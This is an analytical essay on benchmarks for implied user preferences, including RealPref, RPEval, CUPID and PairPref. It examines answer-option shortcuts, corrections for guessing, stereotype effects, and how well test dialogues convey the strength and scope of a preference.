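| Blind Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.563 | 0.546 |

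The Easy Test scores are good evidence that the conversations contain enough information to choose the right option. If an assistant does badly on the same questions with a long history, overly vague cues are unlikely to be the cause. The human scores are a little less informative than they seem, because the annotators were graduate students who contributed to the benchmark, and no human took the Blind Test.

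Choosing the right option is also much easier than writing down the preference. A reader who wrongly concludes that the makeup artist dislikes exercising alone would reject the home programme and the weightlifting schedule, and still have an even chance of picking the dance events over the group classes at a gym. The reader can also tell from the options that routine is what matters, which the conversation may not have made clear.

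A stricter version would ask readers to write the preference in their own words before seeing any options, but scoring those answers has its own difficulties. The Easy Test also doesn't check how strong the preference is, because the right option is the same however much she minds gyms.

### The odd one out

Without any information about the user, a model should get about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got more than half right. Guo and colleagues suspect that it picks the option that differs from the rest.

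Their explanation is that when a user dislikes one thing and accepts everything else, an option is wrong only if it contains the disliked thing, so all three wrong options must contain it and the right one must not. For the makeup artist, the three wrong options are all regular exercise programmes, so the dance events stand out. Guo and colleagues call this pattern "systematically unavoidable" for dislikes.

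The problem seems to be wider than that. Another of their examples is the traveller who prefers traditional lodgings to modern hotels, a relative preference rather than a plain dislike. The options are a traditional inn in Kyoto, a sleek hotel in Tokyo, a capsule hotel and a Western-style hotel with a rooftop bar. The inn again stands out, but many people would suggest it to any visitor to Japan, so common sense alone could lead to the same choice.

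Language models are good at exploiting patterns in the answer options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) tested them with an older check in which the model sees the options but not the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) used the same method and found that all twelve models tested scored well above chance. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of a set of school science questions correctly from the options alone.

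In one of those questions, the options for best demonstrating an exothermic reaction were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle and got the question wrong.

That repair is harder for dislikes, since the right option cannot be another gym routine. But the researchers could keep the options and change the user. A second user might hate crowds and loud music and love following a plan, which would make the weightlifting schedule the right answer. A model that always picks the dance events would then get one of the two questions wrong. Guo and colleagues used a true-or-false format instead, which leaves the model no other options to compare. The Blind Test score of 0.546 suggests this removes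 most of the shortcut.

A question can be good even if a model can guess the answer from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a list with a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might use a shallow trick and pick the can because it is the only drink. It might instead infer that the missing question is about recycling and answer that, which takes some of the knowledge the question was meant to test. The paper's toolkit therefore flags a shortcut only when models choose the right option but fail to reconstruct the question.

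This leniency makes sense for science questions but not for tests of implied preferences. A model might look at the four exercise options and deduce that the user must dislike routine. That deduction is based on how someone wrote the test rather than on anything the user said. It would also be useless in practice, because real users do not supply three wrong answers along with their requests.

### Correcting for guesses

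The Blind Test can serve as a baseline for other scores. Suppose an assistant infers the answer from the conversation for a share *k* of the questions and always gets these right. On the rest, it does as well as it would without the conversation, which is the blind score *b*. Its total score *s* is then *k* + (1 − *k*) × *b*, and solving for *k* gives:

*k* = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the corrected score is (0.972 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563), or about 94%, for stylistic cues and 91% for experience cues. The true-or-false scores, corrected with their own baseline of 0.546, are 93% and 89%. The two formats then agree closely, which is some reason to trust the correction here.

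The correction makes a much larger difference to middling scores. An assistant that gets 70% of the multiple-choice questions right would seem to have inferred the answer 60% of the time if chance is the baseline. That figure falls to 31% when the blind score is used instead.

Teachers have used corrections like this for a century. For true-or-false questions with a baseline of 0.5, the formula subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, a rule that dates from 1920. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* notes that the rule is mainly criticized for ignoring partial knowledge, because it treats every examinee as either knowing the answer or guessing blindly.

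Partial knowledge is common when people only imply what they want. The reader who thinks the makeup artist dislikes exercising alone has learned enough from the conversation to narrow four options to two. If an assistant did the same on every question and then chose between the two at random, it would score 0.5. That is below the blind score, so the formula would give it −14%, as if reading the conversation had made its answers worse.

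The formula also assumes that questions where the assistant fails to infer the preference are no harder to guess than the others. If they are harder, the formula underestimates how often the assistant inferred the preference. Each assistant also needs its own Blind Test, on the same questions and with the same instructions, because a stronger model might spot the odd option more often.

Another approach is to remove questions that a model can guess. For PersonaMem-v2, Jiang and colleagues discarded any question that a chatbot could answer correctly without the conversation history. They also checked that only one option reflected the preference and that the text was clean. Only about 30% of the generated questions passed all the filters. GPT-5 did the checking, so another model may still be able to guess some of the questions that remain.

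### Common sense and stereotypes

Even if no model can guess the answer from the question alone, a model may be able to guess it once it knows who is asking. Jiang and colleagues studied this by giving each invented user some preferences that fit a stereotype of that person, some that contradict it and some that are neutral. To check these labels, they showed a model each preference alone, had it guess what kind of person would hold it, and compared the guess with the invented user.

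*SubtleMemory* (2026) lists the preferences of one such user, who celebrates traditional Nigerian holidays. The stereotypical preferences include spicy jollof rice. The anti-stereotypical ones include Nordic crime series and Scandinavian-inspired home design, and a neutral one is homemade pizza.

Across the OpenAI models that Jiang and colleagues tested, accuracy was 48.9% for stereotypical preferences, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for anti-stereotypical ones. They take this as a sign that the models rely on what is typical of a group rather than what the individual has said. That seems likely, though the model that wrote the conversations may also have produced clearer cues for stereotypical preferences. The filter for guessable questions could not have detected this stereotyping, because it uses a model that sees no history and so doesn't know which group the user belongs to.

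A good reader with little evidence should rely on background knowledge, which would set the starting probabilities in the Bayesian example. But if a benchmark is full of stereotypical preferences, an assistant could score well using background knowledge alone.

IP-Dialog is designed to derive preferences from the user's personal attributes. Each user has twelve: age, gender, income, profession, residence, health, a hobby and five personality traits. GPT-4o wrote the questions, chose up to five relevant attributes for each, and used them to write the answer key. In one example from its instructions, a cook with low openness who lives in the countryside asks whether to pursue a graduate degree in music. The correct answer is no. Her profile lists cooking as her hobby but doesn't include her opinion of music, so the answer depends on an assumption about what people like her want.

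Another item asks whether a user will share car journeys to save money. The user is organized, reserved, open to new experiences, well paid and lives in a rural area. The official analysis gives reasons for and against, and the correct answer is listed as "No." An assistant could infer all five attributes correctly and still reasonably answer "Yes."

Peng and colleagues gave people the attributes directly, instead of having them infer the attributes from dialogue, and asked them 50 questions. People scored an average of 68.8 against the answer key, compared with 81.8 for GPT-4o and 76.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peng and colleagues conclude that such tasks favour models, which have broad knowledge and notice subtle details. However, GPT-4o may have scored highest because it had written the answer key. Claude had been better than GPT-4o at inferring attributes from dialogue, but fell behind when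 the task was to match GPT-4o's answers. With only 50 questions, the difference could also be due to chance.

Stereotypes can enter through the cues as well. In one dialogue, the user is meant to be a woman, and the cue is "My girlfriends keep raving about Notion", a note-taking app. Some reviewers doubted that this was enough. Peng and colleagues reply that women use the word for their friends more often than men do, and that people mostly have friends of their own gender. Both points make it more likely that the user is a woman, but a man with several girlfriends, or a woman talking about partners, could say the same thing. If a later question is answered based on the user's gender, the answer relies on two generalizations, one about how women talk and one about what they want.

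Guo and colleagues tried to block such shortcuts by ruling out guessable preferences, but they also required each preference to be consistent with the user's profile. These rules conflict because a preference that fits the person is easier to guess. For example, the user who gave up sugary sodas prefers herbal tea and fresh fruit because she values a balanced lifestyle, so an assistant that recommended healthy snacks to everyone would satisfy her.

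Neither the Blind Test nor the Easy Test measures how much the user's profile alone reveals about the preference. The Blind Test removes the conversations about the user's life along with those about the preference, so the model's input no longer includes the fact that she is a makeup artist. The Easy Test leaves the cues in. To measure the effect of the profile, researchers would have to keep the life-event conversations and delete only the sessions with cues.

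### Controls that would expose each shortcut

Removing parts of a test item one at a time shows which parts give the answer away. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) did this for RACE++, a set of reading exercises with four options per question. Systems got 41.8% right when they saw only the options, 57.3% when they also saw the question, and 85.0% when they saw the passage too. The same approach would suit tests of implied preferences, with the conversation in place of the passage.

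| Possible fault | Control condition | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| One option stands out | Show only the options | Accuracy is well above chance |
| The query or common sense suggests the answer | Show the query and options without any history | Accuracy is higher than with the options alone |
| The user's background predicts the preference | Keep the history but delete the sessions with cues | Accuracy is higher than without any history |
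| The model ignores what this user said | Pair the same question with two users who need different answers | The model picks the same option for both |
| The conversation contains too little evidence | Show only the sessions with cues, and have readers write down the preference before they see any options | Readers disagree with the target or with one another |

Deleting the cues also shortens the history, which could itself change the score. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests how well LLM judges decide whether a response makes proper use of what the user has revealed. To control for length, the researchers took 50 scenarios and deleted either the turns with the relevant evidence or the same number of unrelated turns. Without the evidence, the judge wrongly flagged most of the correct responses as errors. Deleting unrelated turns made almost no difference. Scores on a sound test of implied preferences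 should likewise change much more when the cues are deleted than when unrelated turns are.

Deleting everything except the evidence can also mislead. *PersEvalBench* examined 50 false alarms from that condition and traced 78% to the loss of the surrounding dialogue. For example, the judge thought a correct response had borrowed information from another task. The Easy Test shortens conversations in a similar way, so when a reader fails one of its items, researchers should try the full history before concluding that the cues are too weak.

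## Strength: whether the conversation shows how much the user cares

A reader can infer the right preference from a conversation but easily misjudge how much the user cares about it, because other features of the conversation look like signs of a strong preference.

### Certainty, frequency and fit

How certain users are is separate from how much they care. One user may be sure that they like tea slightly better than coffee, while another who only suspects that shellfish made them ill may want to avoid it entirely until they have seen a doctor. Phrases such as "I think" or "probably" are evidence of doubt, and an assistant that took them as signs of a weak preference would fail the second user.

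The assistant's confidence that a user has a preference is also different from how much the user cares about it. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extracts preferences from real chatbot conversations to study whether stored preferences narrow an assistant's answers. For each preference, the extracting model records its confidence on a scale from 0.1 to 0.95, whether the user likes or dislikes the thing, how long the preference is likely to last, and any emotion attached to it. The record has no field for strength. A program that later uses the record might treat a confidence of 0.95 as a sign that the user cares a great deal, when it only means that the evidence was clear.

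How often a user mentions something is also a poor guide to how much they care about it. A barista may ask about coffee every day without caring much for it, while someone with a nut allergy may mention it only once. In one MemBubble conversation, a French-speaking user asks for a short introduction to the guitarist Pat Metheny and calls him a genius who opened new musical horizons. His name then appears in reply after reply, mostly because she is having a message about him translated and questions how the assistant handled an idiom. Her description of him shows that she admires him, but most of the repetitions add no further evidence.

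How strongly a user holds a preference is also separate from whether it applies to the present request. A vegetarian who asks for help with a spreadsheet still cares about avoiding meat, but that preference is irrelevant to the task. A preference may not apply even when it shares a topic with the request. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when a remembered preference should guide an answer, lists confusing topic with applicability as one possible reason why models misuse preferences.

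*MAESTRO* (2026), a system that adapts an app's screens to what the user says, stores the strength and fit of each preference separately. One field marks the preference as hard (the system must satisfy it) or soft (it should do so if possible). Another lists the stages of the task where the preference applies.

### How RPEval's labels combine strength and scope

RPEval has one label where MAESTRO has two fields. Two levels of strength and two kinds of request make four cases, but RPEval's definitions assign them only three labels.

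| | Request within the preference's scope (a restaurant) | Request outside it (a reading list) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak preference (likes spicy food) | Support | Ignore |
| Strong preference (is a vegetarian) | Dominate | Ignore |

Ignore items therefore mainly test scope. An assistant can get all of them right without knowing how much the user cares, and they make up 691 of the 953 test items. Only the other 262 (27%) require the assistant to tell Support from Dominate, which mainly tests strength.

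Fit also affects the choice between Support and Dominate. Feng and colleagues reserve Dominate for requests whose focus fully matches the preference. A vegetarian planning a long walk with a stop for lunch has a strong preference, but it affects only a small part of the answer. The wording of a request can matter too. The user who does not like films longer than two hours asks for highly rated recent films "that I might enjoy", which gives the assistant a reason to consider the user's taste. If the user had asked which films had the best reviews this year, Support would be easier to defend, even though the user would dislike long films just as much.

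*MemCalib* (2026), a later benchmark of memory use, tests models on 150 of RPEval's queries and takes the labels to mean how much a model should use each preference, which seems right. If an assistant treats a Dominate item as Support, the score alone doesn't show whether it misjudged the preference's strength or its scope.

### Tone as evidence of strength

RPEval sets the strength of its written preferences when GPT-4.1 revises them. For a Dominate item, the model must revise the preference so that someone who held it would reject any answer that contradicted it. For a Support item, the person should also welcome some general suggestions. Feng and colleagues ask for weak preferences to be written in a casual, plain style, and strong ones in a stronger tone with more detail and emotion.

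Suppose the weak version is "The user quite likes quiet restaurants" and the strong version is "The user finds noisy restaurants unbearable and has more than once walked out in the middle of a meal". The model that turns the strong version into a dialogue might have the user remark that last night's bistro was "a bit loud". The dialogue would sound natural and still show that the user likes quiet, but it would no longer support the label Dominate, which it would still carry.

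Tone can also reveal the label. If only the strong preferences are emotional, a model can tell Dominate from Support without reading the query. Researchers could test for this by hiding the query. The test set has 129 Support items and 133 Dominate items, so a model that always guessed Dominate would be right 51% of the time. A model could legitimately score somewhat higher, because a strong preference is more likely to dominate an answer, but a score near 90% would mean that it hardly needs the query to predict the label. Pairing each strong preference with several requests, some outside its scope, would make tone a much less useful shortcut.

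It is unclear how closely GPT-4.1 followed the instructions about tone. "The user does not like movies longer than two hours" is a Dominate preference, but it is about the plainest sentence in Feng and colleagues' published examples. An Ignore preference is much warmer, describing a user who enjoys delicate tableware and believes it adds a sense of ritual to everyday life. One possible reason is that some Dominate items come from PrefEval, whose preferences were not written under these instructions. If those items kept their original style, a model might recognize Dominate preferences by PrefEval's style, which would be a different kind of shortcut.

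Tone is an unreliable sign of how much a user cares, in real conversations as well as in benchmarks. People can state a firm commitment flatly, as in "I'm a vegetarian," and many exaggerate when they say they would die without coffee. Usually, better evidence is what a user gives up for a preference. Someone who leaves a noisy restaurant after ordering, or pays twice as much for a room on a quiet street, shows how much quiet matters to them. A dialogue writer could ask for such details, which are also harder to lose in rewriting than an adjective.

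The strength of a preference is easiest to judge from single words, but implied preferences tend to lack them. MAESTRO takes "must", "only" and "need" as signs of a hard preference and "prefer", "ideally" and "want" as signs of a soft one, and treats unclear cases as soft. That is reasonable for an app that deals with stated wishes, but the same rule would class almost everything as soft, including an allergy, when people only imply what they want.

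### Whether language models flatten intensity

Some evidence suggests that models tone down strong feelings when they write. In *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, Kim and Khalid (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to write responses with requested levels of pleasantness and energy, each on a scale from −1 to 1. A separate model scored the responses. Kim and Khalid then calculated the slope, or how much the score rose for each one-point rise in the request. If the responses had matched the requests exactly, the slope would have been 1. It was 0.26 for pleasantness and 0.13 for energy. When asked for a pleasantness of 1, Llama wrote responses that scored only about 0.19 on average.

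The correlation between requested and measured pleasantness was nevertheless 0.94, because the model nearly always changed the text in the right direction. A researcher who checked only whether stronger requests produced stronger text would have found nothing wrong.

Kim and Khalid trace the problem to training. Their method has the model write several candidate responses and then rewards it for favouring the one closer to the target. The candidates were rarely extreme, so there was little extreme writing to reward. Training on more extreme targets, with more numerous and more varied candidates, raised the slope for pleasantness to 0.40, and to 0.44 in another small model, Qwen3-8B. Asked to respond warmly to news of a breakthrough in autism research, the original model wrote of "a very encouraging development", and the retrained one wrote, "I'm thrilled to hear about the latest breakthrough".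 The slope for energy barely changed on average in Llama. No human readers took part, so some of the flattening could come from the scoring model, which was noticeably worse at judging energy than pleasantness.

*Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) compares human social media posts with replies and continuations by Gemma, Llama and Claude. Most of the generated text was less intense than the original posts, particularly in anger, fear, disgust and joy. The continuations are the more informative comparison because a calm reply to an angry post may be appropriate.

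Models can be made to write less flatly. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers pushed a model's internal activity towards a chosen emotion while it wrote, and people rated the results. As the push grew stronger, perceived intensity increased for all six emotions except surprise. The average rating rose from 0.75 to 4.86 for disgust and from 0.85 to 4.80 for fear.

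None of these studies examined GPT-4.1 rewriting preferences, and emotional intensity isn't the same as strength, since a person can refuse meat calmly. But RPEval uses emotion to convey strength, so if GPT-4.1 dampened emotion, it would weaken the strong preferences in particular. It therefore matters whether anyone compared the finished dialogues with the originals.

### What RPEval's annotators checked

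GPT-4.1 was given each item's intended label when it graded the items. Agreeing that a label fits is easier than working it out unaided, as with the attributes in IP-Dialog. When people relabelled a random sample of the items that had received full marks, about 80% of their labels matched the intended ones.

For the test set, two annotators independently labelled about 1,000 pairs of preference and query without seeing GPT-4.1's label. Both chose the same label as the model in 91.8% of cases. In the rest, annotators who had disagreed read the model's reasons and could withdraw their objections. Feng and colleagues kept the 4.4% of items for which this resolved the disagreement and discarded the other 3.8%. Mislabelled items could therefore be removed but not relabelled, and the model's reasons could have swayed the annotators. Still, 91.8% agreement before they saw those reasons is high for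 a subjective judgement.

That agreement is about written preferences, though, and the dialogues in the implicit test set inherit the labels of those preferences. The paper describes human annotation in building and filtering the dataset and in checking the LLM judge, but it reports no separate human check of whether the dialogues kept the strength or scope of the original preferences. The human accuracy given for comparison, 95% on single preferences, is also for written preferences, and the paper gives no such figure for the dialogues. If models do worse on the dialogues, as a later section discusses, some of the difference could come from dialogues that no longer justify their labels.

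### A round-trip check

To test whether a dialogue shows how much the user cares, researchers could ask readers who have seen neither the original preference nor the query to read the dialogue, write down the preference in one sentence, and rate its strength as mild, moderate or strict. Readers should also be able to answer "can't tell", because a dialogue that gives no sign of strength is different from one that conveys a mild preference.

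Other people would rate the original sentences on the same scale. RPEval's labels can't replace these ratings because the labels also depend on the query. With at least two readers for each dialogue, researchers could distinguish an unclear dialogue from a careless reader. They would first compare the preferences themselves and leave out any dialogue whose readers wrote down a different preference from the original, since those readers' strength ratings would be for the wrong preference.

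Suppose 60 dialogues pass this first comparison, 20 at each level of strength, and no reader answers "can't tell". These invented results show what flattening might look like:

| Strength of the original | Readers say mild | Readers say moderate | Readers say strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Moderate | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Strict | 3 | 10 | 7 |

The readers match the original in 35 of 60 cases, or 58%. This figure has two faults. It includes matches that would occur by chance, and it counts a strict preference that seems mild as no worse than one that seems moderate. *Weighted kappa*, a common measure of agreement on ordered scales, corrects both. With *O* for the observed number in each cell, *E* for the number expected by chance, and *w* for the penalty, the formula is:

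κ = 1 − Σ*wO* / Σ*wE*

The usual penalty is the square of the distance between the two ratings, so it is 0 for a match, 1 for neighbouring levels, and 4 for mild against strict. Here 22 dialogues are one level off and 3 are two levels off, so the observed penalty is 22 + (3 × 4) = 34. The number of dialogues expected by chance in each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 60. Applying the same penalties to these expected counts gives 76, so kappa is 1 − 34/76, or about 0.55. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

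Feng and colleagues used the same statistic to compare their LLM judge with human annotators, and got 0.87 for ratings of how serious an assistant's errors were. Applying the statistic to the dialogues would require no new method.

But kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors. In the invented table, readers underestimate the strength of 21 dialogues and overestimate only 4. They recognize just 7 of the 20 strict preferences, which are the ones an assistant most needs to notice. Kim and Khalid's slope shows the pattern. If mild counts as 1, moderate as 2 and strict as 3, the average ratings for the three rows are 1.15, 1.65 and 2.20. The order is right, but the ratings rise by only about half a point for each point in the originals.

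Tan and colleagues ran a similar check on real conversations. One model extracted a preference, and a model from another company then compared it with the conversation. The second model could reject the preference as "overgeneralized" if the stored version "inflates generality or strength". Two people repeated the comparison and agreed with each other 93.5% of the time. The second model's judgments matched one person's 86.0% of the time and the other's 90.5%.

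If applied to RPEval's dialogues, this comparison should catch some of the flattening, since a strict target preference would seem stronger than a mild dialogue supports. It would miss dialogues that express a preference more strongly than the target does, as when the simulated user turns "I avoid spicy foods" into avoiding them "entirely". It also combines strength and generality in one category. The checking model is given the preference before it judges, which makes its task easier than that of a reader who has only the dialogue.

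A language model could replace some of the human readers, but only after researchers had compared its ratings with theirs. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) found that specially trained models were substantially better than general-purpose models at rating the intensity of emotions in text. A general-purpose judge might therefore miss the differences that the round trip is meant to reveal.

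### RealPref's four types

RealPref has no scale of strength. Guo and colleagues instead sort preferences into relative, negative, exclusive and positive ones, according to what each implies about the alternatives. The types affect the score for how well an open-ended answer conforms to the preference, which runs from 1 to 5. Suppose an assistant suggests either a dance night together with a gym class, or the gym class alone:

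| Type | Example | Dance night and gym class | Gym class only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Prefers dancing to the gym | 3 | 1 |
| Negative | Doesn't accept the gym | 2 | 1 |
| Exclusive | Accepts only dancing | 2 | 1 |
| Positive | Likes dancing | 4 if the answer is mostly about dancing | 3 |

The preference types partly capture strength, since an answer that would clearly violate the first three preferences gets a middling score under the fourth. But they don't distinguish between strong and weak preferences of the same type. Someone who finds coriander slightly soapy and someone with a dangerous peanut allergy both have negative preferences, and an assistant that includes the unwanted food among its suggestions gets a 2 in both cases. A relative preference can likewise be slight or passionate.

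The conversation may not reveal the type of preference either. Guo and colleagues class the makeup artist's preference as negative, but she says the flash mob was more fun than any gym session, and that comparison suggests a relative preference. An assistant that took her literally and offered both a dance night and a gym class would get a 3 if her preference counted as relative, but it gets only a 2 because they count it as negative.

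Exclusive preferences are the hardest to imply. One of RealPref's users is only interested in street food and fusion cooking, and generally refuses classic fine dining. A happy evening at a food stall would show that she likes street food. She would have to turn down several different kinds of restaurant to show that her interest is limited to these two styles, and make an occasional exception to show that her refusal of fine dining isn't absolute. Two or three short sessions leave little room for that. Guo and colleagues never mention strength in their instructions for writing implicit conversations.

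## Scope: whether the conversation shows where the preference applies

An assistant can infer the right preference and judge correctly how much the user cares about it, but still apply it to the wrong request. To avoid this, the assistant also needs to understand the preference's scope, meaning which subjects, people, occasions and times it applies to.

### Subject, person, occasion and time

Guo and colleagues describe a user who strongly prefers bullet points and a concise structure in work emails. They think an assistant could reasonably extend this preference to the summary of a project meeting, but should not conclude that the user is impatient and reply bluntly in casual chat. The wording of the preference doesn't settle every case. A condolence note to a colleague is also a work email, but hardly anyone would want it in bullet points.

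A user's preference may not apply when the request is for someone else. In one RPEval example, a parent who favours meat and soy for the protein says that their child now likes vegetables, and asks for fresh, healthy dishes for the weekend. GPT-4.1 suggested five dishes, each with chicken, tofu, egg, beef or shrimp. Feng and colleagues label the preference "Ignore" because the request is about the child's food. The case is hard because the parent will probably eat the same meal. One tofu dish might have pleased them both, but GPT-4.1 applied the parent's preference to all five.

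*Occasion.* Another RPEval user enjoys challenging routes when travelling and asked for a family-friendly weekend drive with children. GPT-4.1 proposed three kilometres of unpaved gravel, a hike on a wild section of the Great Wall and a trek through a stream. A family drive is travel, so the written preference covers it if read literally, and only the occasion makes the preference a bad guide.

A conversation may not show how long a preference will last. Suppose the makeup artist asks for ten-minute dinners throughout the wedding season. She may have permanently lost interest in cooking, or she may want quick meals only until her bookings stop in autumn. Her requests in June would look the same either way.

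An assistant might set aside the user's preference for hard roads on the family drive for either of two reasons. Perhaps the user likes hard roads only when travelling without the children, so the preference doesn't apply to this drive. Or perhaps they would enjoy a hard road that weekend too, but the children's safety matters more. An assistant can work out the second reason from general knowledge, but it needs evidence about this user to work out the first, so a test of implied preferences has to put that evidence in the conversation.

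Even when a preference is written out, people find it hard to judge where it stops applying. In the blind labelling that Feng and colleagues use as a human baseline, people matched 86% of the Ignore labels, compared with 100% of Support and 98% of Dominate labels.

### Why a story leaves the scope open

One of RealPref's target preferences is for quirky boutique hotels or artist-run guesthouses over large hotel chains. Suppose a conversation conveys it through a single story, in which the user says that the big chain hotel where she stayed last month had no character and that she won't be going back. At least four preferences fit:

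- She dislikes that particular hotel.
- She dislikes large hotel chains (the target).
- She dislikes hotels of any kind and would rather rent a flat.
- She dislikes chains of any kind, including restaurants and coffee shops.

She would complain about this stay whichever of the four preferences she holds, so a reader can't tell from the story which one it is, as with the treadmill joke. The story is evidence that her preference applies to this hotel, but it doesn't show how far the preference extends. A reader who picks one of the four is guessing from what people are usually like.

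Complaints about three different chains would make the first reading unlikely, but the other three would remain.

Knowing the user's reason helps more, although it can show that the preference applies to different things than expected. If she complains that the lift in a chain hotel kept her awake, she probably wants to avoid noise rather than large hotel chains. Her preference would then apply to a noisy guesthouse but not to a quiet chain hotel.

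This is a difficulty for RPEval's implicit version, because the model that writes each dialogue doesn't see the query. It could convey a user's taste for challenging routes by describing either a solo climb or a happy week of scrambling up mountains with the children. From the solo climb, a reader may infer that the preference applies only to solo trips, which makes Ignore the obvious label for the family drive. Ignore would be hard to defend if the dialogue described the week with the children.

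### CUPID: preferences that depend on context

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which the conversation history contains evidence of where a preference applies. In the opening example, a researcher wants help writing a paper. When the co-author is Dr Chen, the researcher wants the text to focus on classical methods, because the two have disagreed before. When the co-author is Dr Park, who advocates computational methods, the researcher wants to embrace those.

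Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated most of the data. For each of 252 invented people, it wrote eight *context factors*, such as a colleague, a place or a tool, and a preference to go with each. The preferences concern how the assistant should do a task, such as that instructions must break complex procedures into small numbered steps, with checks after each major section.

In each session, the simulated user's first message names the factor but not the preference. The user then scores each draft from 1 to 10 against the hidden preference and hints at what is wrong with the draft, until one earns a 10. This feedback reveals the preference over about six turns.

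Kim and colleagues made three test items from each person's sessions, or 756 in all. Every item has eight earlier sessions and a new request, and at least one earlier session has the same factor and preference as the request. The three types differ in what else the history contains:

- A *consistent* item has no further requirement.
- A *contrastive* item also has a session in which a different factor goes with the opposite preference, as with Dr Chen and Dr Park.
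- A *changing* item also has an older session in which the user held the opposite preference about the same factor.

A model picked out messages that might express each preference, and two annotators checked them. Kim and colleagues counted a preference as expressed if either annotator thought so, which is a lenient rule. They also edited about 9% of the items by hand.

The benchmark has two tasks. In the *inference* task, the assistant writes the preference that applies to the new request. GPT-4o splits both this answer and the target into separate requirements and compares them. *Precision* is the share of the assistant's requirements that belong to the target, and *recall* is the share of the target's requirements that the assistant found, with half marks for partial matches. If the target is numbered micro-steps with verification points, and the assistant writes "numbered micro-steps,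 a friendly tone and British spelling", its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2, and its F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.4. An assistant that brings in preferences from other contexts loses precision, so precision is the better guide to over-broad inference.

In the *generation* task, the assistant answers the request, and GPT-4o rates from 1 to 10 how well the answer satisfies the preference.

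Kim and colleagues tested ten models from 2025 or earlier, all now well behind the best. None exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall. The table gives their F1 scores on the inference task. In the last column, the models saw only the earlier sessions that involved the same preference as the request.

| Model | Consistent | Contrastive | Changing | Relevant sessions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 76.3 |
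| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 65.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8 | 24.7 | 37.4 | 52.5 |
| Mean of all ten models | 42.1 | 39.9 | 47.4 | 66.6 |

Removing the irrelevant sessions raised the mean by more than 20 points, so a large part of the difficulty was working out which sessions mattered. Kim and colleagues read 50 of the worst answers from each of two models. Of DeepSeek-R1's errors, 86% came from using a preference that belonged to another context. Llama 3.1 405B made this error in 40% of cases, and in 50% it ignored the history and gave a preference that was obvious from the request or from common sense.

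Having models summarize each session and then work from the summaries helped weaker models extract preferences from every session, but it did not help them choose the one that applied. Mistral 7B gained 13 points on the inference task, while the strongest models gained little or got slightly worse. Most of the improvement was in recall.

Scores on the generation task followed a similar pattern, ranging from 4.76 out of 10 for Mistral 7B to 7.68 for DeepSeek-R1. When Kim and colleagues gave the models the correct preference, the scores rose to between 7.36 and 9.72, so most of the models could satisfy the preference once they knew it.

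CUPID makes scope easier to infer than it usually is, because each session has exactly one factor that matters and the user names it at the start. An assistant could do well by searching the history for "Dr Chen". The parent with the high-protein diet doesn't name the factor, so an assistant would have to notice that the preference depends on who is eating.

### PairPref: the same preference in two situations

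*PairPref*, from September 2026, tests whether an assistant changes its answer when only the situation changes. Each of its 1,227 pairs has one stored preference, one request and two situations. The preference should guide the answer in only one of the situations.

In one pair, the user thinks food isn't worth ordering unless it's mouth-numbingly spicy. In both situations, the user asks, "What should I order?" In the first, the user is at a noodle place choosing dinner for one. In the second, the user is sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. Neither situation says whether to follow the preference, so the assistant has to infer from the hiccups that this person can't take much chilli.

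The pairs cover 45 preferences and eight kinds of situation. The largest group, with 296 pairs, changes whom the answer is for. The other groups change the companions (205), the user's physical state (191), the occasion (163), the time available (136), the resources (110), the user's emotional state (72) or the user's role (54).

The assistant receives the preference in writing among 15 other memories, and each situation is a separate test. In the *selection* format, it chooses among the same four replies in both situations. One follows the preference, one departs from it and acknowledges doing so, one departs from it without comment, and one is off topic. In the *free-generation* format, the assistant writes its own answer, and an LLM judge decides whether the answer uses the preference and suits the situation. A pair of situations counts as a success only if both answers are right.

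| Model | Chooses the preference when it applies | Chooses it when it does not apply | Pair success, selection | Pair success, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 66.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 57.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 57.9% | 18.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 23.6% | 3.6% |

The other four models tested succeeded on 54% to 60% of pairs in selection and 6% to 14% in free generation. These rates are not directly comparable because the formats have different scoring rules, and free-generation scoring also excludes pairs in which either answer hedged by offering one option for each case. Still, all eight models used the preference in both situations in most free-generation pairs, from 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.0% for Grok 4.6.

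In control runs of the selection test without the situation, five models chose the preference-based reply about equally often on both sides of a pair, as they should. Without the stored memories, they still chose it 30% to 40% of the time where it was right and only 2% to 3% of the time where it was wrong. For each model, this gap was more than half the size of the gap with the full input. The situation and the replies alone therefore reveal part of the answer. For example, few people would order extra chillies for a companion with hiccups, whatever they knew about the user's tastes.

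A stricter instruction told the models that a preference can be true without applying. This reduced wrong uses of the preference, but the models also missed more cases where it did apply. Claude Opus 5's wrong uses fell from 11.5% to 3.6% of cases, while its correct uses fell from 76.4% to 67.6%. Correct uses fell in seven of the eight models.

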